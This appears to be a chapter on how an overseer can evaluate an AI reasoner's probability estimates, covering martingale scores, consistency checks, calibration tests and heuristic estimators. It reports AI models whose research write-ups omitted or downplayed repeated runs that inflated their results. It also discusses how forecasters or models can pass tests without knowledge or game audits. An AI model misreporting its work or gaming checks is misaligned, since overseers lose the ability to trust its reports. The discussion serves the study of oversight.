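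Averaging is a poor way to combine what the two systems know, although giving up deference may be sensible, for example if they tend to overstate their confidence. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* shows that an average that gives fixed positive weight to at least two forecasts is under-confident. Averaging can also hide a decisive discovery. If B reports 0% because it has found an input that crashes the program, the overseer should not settle on the average of 48.5%.

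Multiplying the odds carries the opposite risk, because it treats every answer as separate evidence. Ten copies of one model that each reported 90% would give odds of about 3.5 billion to 1. Easwaran and colleagues suggest reducing the weight of each report when opinions are partly dependent, so that five experts might count as three, but they leave open whether any simple formula handles such correlations in general. If two systems both report 90% and the overseer starts from even odds, the overseer would need to count them as at least 1.4 independent systems to justify installing the program.

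In *The Value of Independence between Experts*, Wright (2024) distinguishes deciding autonomously from having different perspectives and argues that both are valuable in a group. Two AI systems that answer separately meet the first condition, but they may not meet the second if they learned from much the same code and documentation. Both could easily miss a kind of bug that rarely appears in that material.

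A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of all programs are safe and each system gives the wrong verdict on 10% of programs, whether safe or unsafe. If their mistakes are independent, a program that both call safe is safe 98.8% of the time. Suppose instead that both systems are always wrong on a particular 6% of programs, half of them safe. Their other mistakes are independent, and each system is still wrong on 10% of programs overall. A program that both call safe is then safe only 93% of the time, and the overseer should not install it. The systems also disagree on only 8% of programs instead of 18%, so an overseer who can't check the answers might take their closer agreement as a good sign.

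Adding more systems with the same blind spot wouldn't help. If ten of them all called a program safe, it would be safe only 91% of the time. The ten always agree inside the blind spot, but elsewhere at least one of them often makes a mistake, so they disagree.

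## Testing whether changes of belief can be predicted

An overseer can also watch how a single system's estimates change, since comparing several systems won't reveal a blind spot they all share. Suppose the system estimates the safety of a few hundred programs after a quick look, and again after an hour of analysis. Without knowing which programs are safe, the overseer can check whether the first estimates predict the later changes. If they do, something is wrong with the first estimates, the later ones, or both.

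### Why a predictable change of mind is a fault

Suppose the reasoner will learn exactly one of the facts E₁, …, Eₖ and then conditionalize on it. If it learns Eᵢ, its credence in A becomes P(A | Eᵢ). Its expected later credence is therefore

P(E₁)P(A | E₁) + … + P(Eₖ)P(A | Eₖ).

Each product P(A | Eᵢ)P(Eᵢ) equals P(A and Eᵢ) by the definition of conditional probability. Exactly one of the facts Eᵢ holds, so the products add up to P(A), the reasoner's present credence in A. This equality is the martingale property, which logical inductors satisfy approximately.

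The scanner passes 80 of 100 programs, and 76 of those 80 are safe. Suppose that 4 of the 20 programs it rejects are safe too. Before the scan, the reasoner's credence that a program is safe is 0.80. The scan will raise it to 0.95 with probability 0.8 or lower it to 0.20 with probability 0.2, so its expected value after the scan is 0.76 + 0.04 = 0.80. The reasoner can predict that its credence will probably rise, so people overstate the point a little when they say, as they often do, that a rational reasoner can't predict the direction of its next change of mind. The expected change is still zero, because a fall would be four times as large as a rise but only a quarter as likely.

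If the reasoner's credence were 0.80 but it expected that credence to average 0.88 after the scan, it would already have grounds for 0.88 and should adopt it now. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a patient's estimated risk, which should not tend to keep drifting in one direction after a test result comes in. People often fail this standard. For example, *polarization is not standard bayesian* says that ideological sorting makes people's opinions evolve in predictable ways.

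Thinking about the same code for an hour brings in no new facts, so this derivation doesn't apply, but a simpler argument does. If a reasoner starts with a credence of 0.70 that each program in a group is safe, and its final credences for those programs average 0.77, then at least one of these figures must differ from the fraction that are safe.

### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a test. For each question they take the initial credence b and the later change Δb, and fit a straight line through the results:

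Δb = β₀ + β₁b + error.

The slope β₁, called the Martingale Score, equals the covariance of the change with the initial credence, divided by the variance of the initial credence. If the martingale property holds, the average change is zero at every initial credence, so the slope is zero. A positive slope means that high credences tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative slope means the reverse, as happens when a reasoner overreacts to new information.

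Suppose the reasoner assesses four programs:

| Initial credence | Final credence | Change | Initial credence minus its mean of 0.5 | Product of the last two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.3 | 0.030 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | −0.05 | −0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | +0.05 | +0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | +0.10 | +0.3 | 0.030 |

The products add up to 0.07 and the squares of the fourth column add up to 0.20, so the slope is 0.07 / 0.20 = 0.35. If the pattern holds for other programs, then before the reasoner analyzes a program that starts at 0.70, the overseer can predict that it will end near 0.77.

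The slope doesn't show which credence is wrong. If 77% of the programs that start at 0.70 are safe, the first estimate was too cautious and the analysis corrected it. If only 70% are safe, the analysis made the reasoner overconfident. So a positive score alone doesn't give the overseer enough reason to lower a final estimate of 97%.

A straight line also misses some patterns. If all four credences had risen by 0.1, every change would have been predictable, but the slope would be zero because β₀ would account for the whole rise. *The diachronic Bayesian* (2023) models tests of changing beliefs as betting, which can be more flexible. In a simple version, the overseer starts with $1 and bets on any changes they expect, buying at today's credence and selling at the later one, and never risks more than they have. If the changes are unpredictable on average, the overseer has at most a 1 in 20 chance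 of ever reaching $20.

### Entrenchment in step-by-step reasoning

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on three kinds of question. These involved forecasts from the websites Metaculus and Polymarket, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews.

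The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. They were given no special instructions, told to consider that they might be wrong, or told to argue only for what they already believed. Each method was tried in 54 settings, each with more than 100 questions.

GPT-4o read the reasoning and estimated a credence after each step. Its estimates correlated at 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other models, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people who each judged about 20 problems. However, the prompt asked GPT-4o for its own credence as an independent observer, so some of the measured change may reflect how the arguments affected GPT-4o.

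In step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive, 48 of them statistically significant. Oddly, all three negative scores came from paper decisions where the model was told to argue only for its existing belief. The reported averages are 0.037 for forecasts, 0.103 for opinions and 0.086 for paper decisions. The average for paper decisions seems to omit the three negative scores or ignore their signs, since the published scores average 0.057.

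These slopes apply to a single step of reasoning, so even small ones can add up over many steps. With a slope of 0.037 at each of ten steps, and credences centered on 0.5, a claim that started at 0.70 would end near 0.79 on average.

Telling models to question their beliefs hardly helped. The average score was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 without any. Debate did better, at least on forecasts, where 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

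To test whether entrenchment is associated with inaccuracy, He and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared error of the credences. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. In step-by-step forecasting, settings with a Martingale Score near zero had Brier scores slightly below 0.25, while settings with a Martingale Score around 0.04 had Brier scores above 0.25.

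This comparison is between whole settings, so a weak model might be both entrenched and inaccurate. The association remained, however, after controls for the model, the prompt and other factors. He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate the link for paper decisions. On average, the reasoning still moved credences slightly toward the truth.

### Newer models and noisy readings

Newer models have since replaced all six. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7, and found the opposite pattern. In each of ten rounds, the model chose a batch of experiments, such as combinations of ingredients for a chemical reaction, and saw the results. A judge model estimated how confident it was that each ingredient belonged to the best combination.

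The slopes were negative at every step, even when the prompt disguised the task as a choice among cars, trees and animals. The models' credences changed about three times as much after the first results as after later ones.

Akke and colleagues also compared the size of the models' changes in credence with how much the models learned. One can measure the uncertainty of a credence p as p(1 − p). For a rational reasoner, the expected squared change in credence equals the expected fall in this uncertainty. In the scanner example, both are 0.09. The five models' credences moved more than the fall in their uncertainty justified.

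Models in the newer study kept receiving experimental results, whereas those in the 2025 study mostly reasoned without new evidence, so the contrast between the two doesn't show that models have gone from entrenchment to overreaction over time. *DERELAB* (2026) gave models evidence that conflicted with their earlier conclusions and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning task. Extended thinking reduced the bias in Qwen3-32B.

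Akke and colleagues also found a flaw in the original score. Suppose the judge happens to read an initial credence as too high. The next reading will probably be lower even if the reasoner's credence hasn't changed. Random misreadings therefore give a perfectly rational reasoner a negative slope of

−(variance of the errors) / (variance of the credences + variance of the errors).

If the standard deviation is 0.2 for the true credences and 0.1 for the errors, the slope is −0.01 / 0.05 = −0.2. To correct for this, Akke and colleagues use the reading before the initial one to estimate the slope, because its error affects neither of the two later readings. In a simulation of a rational agent, the correction changed the slope from −0.035 to 0.002, which did not differ significantly from zero. The five models still had negative slopes after the correction.

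Misreadings of this kind push the slope down, so they can't explain the positive scores from 2025. But an overseer who finds a small negative slope may have measured only the judge's errors.

An overseer with access to a model's output probabilities can do without the judge. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) does this by checking the martingale property on the model's predictive distributions. It reports that Fabian Falck and colleagues found violations of this property in 2024, in controlled experiments with simple synthetic data.

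### Comparing answers to related questions

An overseer can also look for conflicts among answers given at the same time. Suppose the reasoner is 97% confident that no input causes a memory error but, when asked separately, gives a 13% chance that some input does. These figures should add up to 100%, but they add up to 110%. The first answer implies a credence of 97% that the program is safe, and the second implies 87%. With the earlier payoffs, the overseer needs a credence above about 95% to install the program, so it has to resolve the conflict first.

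Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed this method for models whose answers people can't judge. A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. They tried it on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human and rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or mirroring a board with no pawns and no castling doesn't change who should win. In 6.1% of 200,000 such positions, the engine's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.1, and in 0.09% they differed by more than 0.5. A search designed to find failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

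*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to ten rules of probability. One rule requires the credence in A to equal the average of the credences in A given B and given not-B, weighted by the probabilities of B and not-B. This is the equation behind the martingale property, but the paper applies it to answers given at one time.

The size of each violation was the profit a bettor could guarantee from it. A forecaster failed a check if this profit was at least as large as a bettor could guarantee against someone who gave a claim 50% and its negation 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the negation check on 58% of questions from prediction websites and 52% of questions based on news articles. It failed the check of the averaging rule on 47% and 45% of them, respectively.

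Some checks predicted accuracy much better than others. The table gives the correlation, across forecasters, between the size of their violations and their Brier scores. A high positive figure means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
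| Averaging over B and not-B | 0.20 | −0.11 |

Consistency with the averaging rule, the rule most similar to the martingale property, predicted accuracy poorly on this measure, though another measure of inconsistency gave a correlation of 0.77 on the website questions. Paleka and colleagues tested only a few forecasters and note that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

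Newer models still fail such checks. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.4, without explicit reasoning, answered equivalent versions of a problem consistently only 50% of the time when the problem involved nested negations.

The best models do very well on other checks. *Latent Coherence* (Potash 2026) tested seven models on the averaging rule in cases where they had to infer B from records. For example, a model might estimate the probability of a news report, then estimate it again supposing the source is careful, and again supposing the source is careless. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed by 1.5 percentage points from the averages implied by its other answers, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by 1.9.

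Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate unstable answers from lasting inconsistency. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average discrepancy, but GLM's mostly varied with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it. Much of Gemini's persisted across wordings, so asking again wouldn't remove it.

In every model, larger discrepancies went with larger errors. This is partly unavoidable, because when two ways of estimating the same probability give different answers, at least one must be wrong. An overseer can still use the discrepancy to decide which claims to check more closely, since calculating it doesn't require knowing the right answer.

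### Making forecasts consistent

Paleka and colleagues tested whether removing inconsistency, a possible sign of error, from a model's forecasts would make them more accurate. They replaced the forecasts with the consistent ones that a bettor would use against the model. The new forecasts were more consistent on the checks they had been corrected for, but not reliably on others, and they were not reliably more accurate.

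In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had more success with a forecaster based on GPT-5.1. For each question, they generated related ones, such as its negation and stricter or looser versions of the same event. They then trained a smaller model to reconcile the forecasts using the reasoning behind each one. This lowered the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced inconsistency by 82% to 90%, depending on the kind.

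Consistency alone improved the forecasts much less. Moving them to a nearby consistent set removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. A language model without the special training also removed every violation, but its Brier score was 4.0% worse than the original forecasts' score. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the written reasoning from their own method, the improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. So most of the gain seems to have come from using the reasons for one forecast to correct another.

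### What a pass proves

A reasoner can pass these tests without knowing anything about programs. If it assigns credences at random and never revises them, its Martingale Score is zero. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes several of Paleka and colleagues' checks, including negation and the averaging rule.

More capable reasoners can also be consistent and wrong. In Potash's test, GPT-6.1 Sol's average discrepancy was 0.08 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), but its average error was 0.34. For probabilities near 50%, an error of 0.34 is about 8 percentage points. Some of this error was unavoidable because some questions described probabilities only in words such as "usually". A discrepancy between two answers sets a minimum for their combined error, but two answers can agree and still be wrong by any amount.

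A failure also doesn't always mean that the reasoner updates badly. Suppose its credence that a program is safe starts at 0.8 for projects with good reputations and at 0.2 for the rest. It then reads a review of each program. It believes that reviewers test the code themselves, and that they are twice as likely to approve a safe program as an unsafe one and twice as likely to reject an unsafe program as a safe one. In fact, reviewers approve every program from a project with a good reputation and reject the rest. The reasoner's credence therefore rises from 0.8 to 0.89 for the first group and falls from 0.2 to 0.11 for the second, which gives a Martingale Score of 0.30. The reasoner has conditionalized perfectly, but its false belief about reviewers makes it count each project's reputation twice.

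Molavi (2021) proves in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* that this problem is general. Observed later credences are guaranteed to average out to the earlier one only if the reasoner has correct beliefs about the evidence it is likely to receive. Without that assumption, if there are finitely many possibilities and the reasoner initially rules none of them out, any pattern of changes is compatible with conditionalization. He et al. cite Molavi when they call the martingale property the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality, but the theorem doesn't support a claim that strong. An overseer may not need to know whether a predictable change comes from a failure to conditionalize or from false beliefs about the evidence, since both are reasons for caution.

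A reasoner that fails this test may still deserve more trust than the overseer's own judgment. Leela Chess Zero gives inconsistent evaluations of some positions, but a human player who overruled it would usually do worse. Akke and colleagues note that an agent can perform its task well while violating the martingale property, or poorly while satisfying it. A failure is most useful when it shows which answers need checking.

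A pass should reassure the overseer less if unreliable reasoners often pass too. Suppose 90% of reliable reasoners and 60% of unreliable ones pass a set of checks. An overseer who starts out 50% confident that a reasoner is reliable should become 60% confident if it passes and 20% confident if it fails.

Training a reasoner on the checks could make a pass even weaker evidence that it is reliable. He and colleagues propose using the Martingale Score as a training objective, partly to find out whether improving the score also improves accuracy. But a model could lower its score by learning never to revise its beliefs. If such training raised the pass rate of unreliable reasoners to 90%, the overseer would have even odds that a reasoner that passed was reliable. Paleka and colleagues suggest guarding against this by having an adversarial system write new checks that it predicts the forecaster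 will fail.

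## Judging a track record

Once people have settled some of the reasoner's claims, the overseer can compare its credences with the outcomes. Unlike these other checks, this shows directly whether the reasoner was right. A reasoner is calibrated if, among the claims to which it gives probability p, a fraction p turn out true. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), A. P. Dawid plots the fraction of rainy days against the forecast chance of rain. The points lie on the diagonal if the forecaster is calibrated.

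### What an overseer who defers must expect

An overseer who follows Reflection adopts whatever credence the reasoner reports. If the reasoner reports 90% confidence in each of 100 claims, the overseer will be 90% confident in each too, and so will expect 90 of them to be true.

The law of large numbers gives a stronger result if the overseer would keep adopting the reasoner's figures after seeing how all earlier claims turned out. The overseer must then be almost certain that the fraction will come close to 90% over a long enough record. Dawid proved a similar theorem about a person's own forecasts. As Foster and Vohra summarize it, people who update by conditioning assign probability zero to the sequences of events on which they would be miscalibrated. Deferring to the reasoner therefore commits the overseer to a prediction that the record can contradict.

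### A hundred claims at 90%

Suppose the reasoner gave each of 100 programs a 90% chance of being safe, and 82 of them were. If each program had an independent 90% chance, the number of safe ones would average 90, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3. A calibrated reasoner would see 82 or fewer safe programs only about 1% of the time, so this one is probably overconfident. The degree of overconfidence is less clear, because the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 73% to 88%.

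The overseer needs a longer record to check high credences. With the earlier payoffs, it should install a program only if the reasoner's credence is above about 95%, so it matters whether claims given 97% credence are true 97% of the time or only 94%. The margin of error shrinks to two percentage points only after about 280 such claims have been settled. All these figures assume that the reasoner's mistakes are independent. If the reasoner misunderstands one widely used function, it could be wrong about twenty programs at once, and the overseer would then learn much less from a hundred claims.

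### Calibrated but uninformative

A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be useless. The table shows four forecasters who assess the same 100 programs, 82 of which are safe. Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* splits the Brier score, or average squared error, into two parts. The calibration score is the average squared gap between a claim's stated credence and f, the fraction of claims with that credence that are true. The refinement score is the average of f(1 − f) over all the claims, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among claims with the same credence. Lower is better for both.

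| Forecaster | Credences | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.90 for all 100 | 0.0064 | 0.1476 | 0.1540 |
| Base rate | 0.82 for all 100 | 0 | 0.1476 | 0.1476 |
| Informed | 0.96 for 75 (72 safe), 0.40 for 25 (10 safe) | 0 | 0.0888 | 0.0888 |
| Timid | 0.90 for the 82 safe, 0.10 for the 18 unsafe | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 |

The base-rate forecaster never gives the overseer a reason to install anything. The informed forecaster is just as well calibrated, but an overseer who installs the 75 programs it rates at 0.96 gains 72 and loses 60, for a net gain of 12.

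The timid forecaster has the worst calibration score of the four but is by far the most useful. An overseer who took its 0.90 literally would install nothing, but one who noticed that programs rated 0.90 always turned out safe could install all 82. An overseer can easily correct miscalibration from a record, but can't easily fill in missing information. Foster and Hart prove that a simple procedure can make such corrections as the outcomes come in, without losing the forecaster's expertise. It replaces each forecast with how often earlier claims with the same forecast were true.

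The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, the standard term for a measure that is reasonable in the sense used for Total Trust: it rewards honest reporting. Someone whose credence is p but who reports q expects a squared error of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is smallest when q = p. The calibration score alone gives no such incentive, since a forecaster who knows every answer could get a perfect score by always stating the base rate.

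The logarithmic score is also proper. It is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the squared error does. When a claim is false, raising the credence in it from 97% to 99.9% raises the logarithmic score from 3.5 to 6.9, but raises the squared error only from 0.94 to 1.00.

### How well current systems know their chances

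In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model stated a probability for each one and then spent about three weeks trying to settle them. An audit left 87 that were clearly stated and had still been open when the model gave its forecasts.

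| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's stated chances add up to nearly 54 successes, but it succeeded 9 times. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by answering 50% every time. If it had always stated the actual success rate of 10.3%, its score would have been about 0.09.

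The forecasts still contained information. A randomly chosen success had a higher stated chance than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, the 71% figure is a rough estimate. The forecasts were also about what the model would achieve, not whether a given statement was true, so they differ somewhat from the credences the overseer has to judge.

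In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents by having three older models review software patches written by the same models. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its patches an average 73% chance of being correct, but only 35% were. Asking the reviewers to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the patch was correct, reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points.

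Some models are overconfident and others are underconfident. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that Claude models understated their confidence when identifying the author of a text, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash claimed an average confidence of 43% and was right 5% of the time. So the overseer needs a track record for the particular model and kind of question.

### Passing a test without knowledge

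Better training may well remove much of this miscalibration, but a good calibration record would not prove that the reasoner knew anything about programs. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does, by choosing forecasts partly at random.

The proof treats forecasting as a game against an imaginary opponent called Nature. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can win by making it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Randomizing the forecasts prevents this, because Nature has to choose the day's weather before the forecaster draws the day's forecast. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short version of the argument.

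1. Fix a large number of days and allow only the forecasts 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%. Nature picks the weather and the forecaster picks a forecasting rule, and either may choose at random. The forecaster tries to keep the calibration score low, and Nature tries to raise it.
2. Suppose Nature had to announce its method first, for example "rain with probability 0.6 after a wet day and 0.3 after a dry one". The forecaster could work out each day's chance of rain and state it to the nearest percent. Over enough days, the calibration score would be close to zero.
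3. By the minimax theorem, a player in a finite game of this kind who may randomize can guarantee the same expected result without hearing the opponent's method. So some randomized rule keeps the expected score close to zero against every possible sequence of weather.

Also checking calibration on every second claim, or on the claims that follow two false ones, would make the overseer's test stricter but wouldn't solve the problem. Foster and Vohra describe a later result by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showing that one randomized scheme can eventually pass all such checks that a computer program could carry out.

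In *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, Sandroni (2003) extended the argument from calibration to any test that reaches a verdict after a finite number of outcomes and that a forecaster who states the true probabilities would pass at least 99% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. A forecaster who knew how the outcomes were generated could state the true probabilities and pass. This holds even if the generating method is drawn by a lottery with known odds, because the lottery is itself a method with its own probabilities. By the minimax theorem, an ignorant forecaster can therefore also pass about 99% of the time on every possible sequence. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this, since a random choice among such tests is another test of the same kind.

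Some tests can reject a forecaster at any time but never finally approve one. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that ignorant forecasters can pass these tests too, unless the test uses predictions that depend on data not yet observed. Shmaya proved that they can also pass practically every test that uses only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made.

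Suppose an overseer trusts any reasoner whose next 1,000 credences pass a set of statistical checks, designed so that a real expert is unlikely to fail. If the reasoner learns each outcome before the next claim, it could pass without reading any code. The overseer could withhold the outcomes until the end, but then even a real expert could fail, as with the billion claims that all depended on one digit of π.

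### Ways around the theorems, and their price

The simplest solution is to stop requiring that every true expert pass. If the overseer draws programs at random from a large pool in which 82% are safe, a forecaster that ignores the code has an expected Brier score of at least 0.148. The overseer could therefore require a score below 0.10 over a long record, and the informed forecaster in the table would pass.

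However, this test rejects honest experts on questions that are hard to predict. Foster and Vohra note that scoring rules are good for comparing forecasters but cannot validate one, because the best achievable score depends on how predictable the events are. For memory errors, the code settles every claim, so an unlimited reasoner would get a perfect score of zero, but the overseer still doesn't know what score to expect from a limited one. More refined versions of this approach restrict the possible processes to those that a forecaster could learn from data, which again requires the overseer to know something about the subject beforehand.

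A second way around the problem is to compare rival reasoners. Suppose reasoner A gives 90% to each claim in a group and reasoner B gives the same claims 60%. They can't both be calibrated on that group, and the outcomes will show which is closer. Feinberg and Stewart's test, which Foster and Vohra describe, checks each forecaster's calibration separately on each combination of forecasts, such as the claims where A says 90% and B says 60%.

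The overseer can also multiply the probabilities each reasoner gave to what happened. If A's probabilities are the true ones, the ratio of B's product to A's has an expected value of at most 1 at every stage, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. A test by Al-Najjar and Weinstein uses a similar comparison and can pick out an informed expert from a pair within a fixed time.

These tests work only if at least one of the rivals is informed. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that if none is, all of them can pass with false forecasts. A comparison can also be inconclusive. In a Metaculus forecasting tournament in summer 2026, a team of professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, but the difference was far from statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Still, an overseer needs only a comparison to choose between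 their own judgment and the reasoner's, and can make one by writing down their credences before seeing the reasoner's.

A third kind of test requires the expert to provide a complete theory at the start, with a forecast for every possible history. Olszewski and Sandroni construct one in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009). A human expert could hardly comply, but an overseer could run copies of an AI system on invented histories and see what it would have forecast. Such a test may take an extremely long time to reject an ignorant forecaster, and how long depends on the forecaster.

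The last way around Sandroni's result is to limit the forecaster's computing power. The ignorant forecaster in his proof may need an enormous amount of computation, and *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) constructs quick tests that exploit this need. One test reads the outcomes as binary digits that may spell out a large number followed by its prime factors. It fails a forecaster only if the factors are correct and the forecaster, having seen the number, gave them a probability below, say, 1%. Someone who knows the true probabilities rarely fails, because events with a probability below 1% rarely happen. But a forecaster that passes on every sequence must give at least 1% to the correct factors of any number, so anyone could factor the number by drawing a few hundred guesses from its forecasts.

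An ordinary charlatan can't solve the hard problem, but a stronger reasoner may be able to solve it and still know nothing about the process it is forecasting, so the escape helps least against a stronger reasoner. Fortnow and Vohra also prove that for any limit on a forecaster's running time, some test defeats every forecaster within that limit. But this test takes more time to run than the forecasters do, so an overseer with less computing power than the reasoner couldn't run it. Foster and Vohra conclude that people should be skeptical when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test.

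### From claims people can check to claims they cannot

Even a highly informative record covers only the claims that someone has settled, and these may not be typical. Suppose the reasoner gives each of 1,000 programs a 97% chance of being safe. Fuzzing or formal proof settles 300 of them, and 291, exactly 97%, turn out safe. Any bugs in the other 700 are too deep for fuzzing to find. If only 90% of those 700 are safe, which nothing in the record would indicate, the overseer will lose an average of 1.1 on each one installed.

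There is some evidence that calibration weakens in this way. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten language models to predict whether they would answer multiple-choice questions correctly. On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. In other domains, their confidence tracked how consistently they gave the same answer, so a model that made the same mistake every time would be confident in it.

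*Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a milder result for a method that corrects confidence scores. Corrections learned on one set of factual questions still improved calibration on other sets, but they helped less the more the sets differed. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on standard forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on less traditional ones. All such studies compare one set of checkable questions with another, because researchers can't measure accuracy on questions that nobody can answer.

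Open-ended research lies in between, since people can judge the results, but only with a lot of work. The research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for training time, and that Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

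The write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If ten runs differ only by chance, the best will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Both models recognized in their transcripts that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. An overseer who built a track record from these write-ups would have counted two failures as successes. The overseer should therefore decide beforehand which claims and runs will count, and record the outcomes independently.

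Random audits can narrow the gap where checking is expensive but possible. The overseer picks some of the 700 unsettled programs at random and pays experts to settle them. With the earlier payoffs, the break-even rate is 20 safe programs in 21. To be 95% confident that more than this share of the 700 are safe, the overseer would need to audit 62 and find them all safe. The reasoner must not know which programs will be audited, or it could take more care with those. Audits also can't include programs the experts can't settle, so the hardest cases would remain untested.

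## Judging an estimate by the arguments given for it

A track record shows how often the reasoner was right about other programs. The overseer could instead ask why the reasoner is 97% confident about this one, and estimate the probability from those reasons alone. Proof checking already works this way, with a fixed program evaluating the proof the reasoner supplies. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether a similar program could handle arguments that fall short of proof. They wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group.

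A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a precisely defined quantity and a set of formally written arguments and returns a best guess. It always returns a number, even with no arguments, whereas a proof checker establishes nothing until it receives a valid proof. Any new argument can change the estimate. Logical inductors also assign probabilities to unproved statements, but they do this by learning from feedback which methods predict well, not by evaluating arguments supplied to them.

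With a good estimator, the overseer could ignore the reasoner's 97% and use the estimator's figure. The reasoner's credences wouldn't need to be honest or calibrated, because the reasoner would only supply arguments. Nobody has built an estimator that works in general, so most of the research is about what a good one would be like.

### Presuming independence

The basic rule, the presumption of independence, is to multiply the probabilities of two events unless there is a reason to think they are related. Suppose a program makes a memory error exactly when an input has an oversized length field and also sets a flag that turns off the length check. If 1 random input in 1,000 has an oversized field and 1 in 50 sets the flag, the default estimate is that 1 input in 50,000 causes an error. If the reasoner shows that every input with an oversized field also sets the flag, the estimate rises to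 1 in 1,000.

Mathematicians often make estimates by presuming independence. About 1 in ln N of the numbers up to N is prime, so this presumption suggests that there are about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes up to N that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and therefore infinitely many such pairs. Known corrections raise the count by about 30%. The same argument also predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime, until someone notices that one number in each pair must be even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

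The argument about consecutive primes led to a probability of 1 for a false claim. Christiano and colleagues explain that these probabilities reflect chance but not the possibility that a new argument will overturn the estimate. An overseer who got 97% from an estimator would have to allow for that possibility separately.

The presumption also makes claims that cover every input look very unlikely. If each of the vast number of possible inputs has even a small independent chance of causing an error, some input almost certainly causes one. The reasoner would have to explain why the chance is zero, for example by showing that a length check guards every write to memory.

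The 2022 paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have:

- It estimates known constants correctly.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
- It respects proofs, so that a proof that a quantity is at least 0 can keep its estimate from falling below 0.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change its estimate.
- Repeating or reordering arguments doesn't change it either.
- It presumes independence when no argument suggests a connection.

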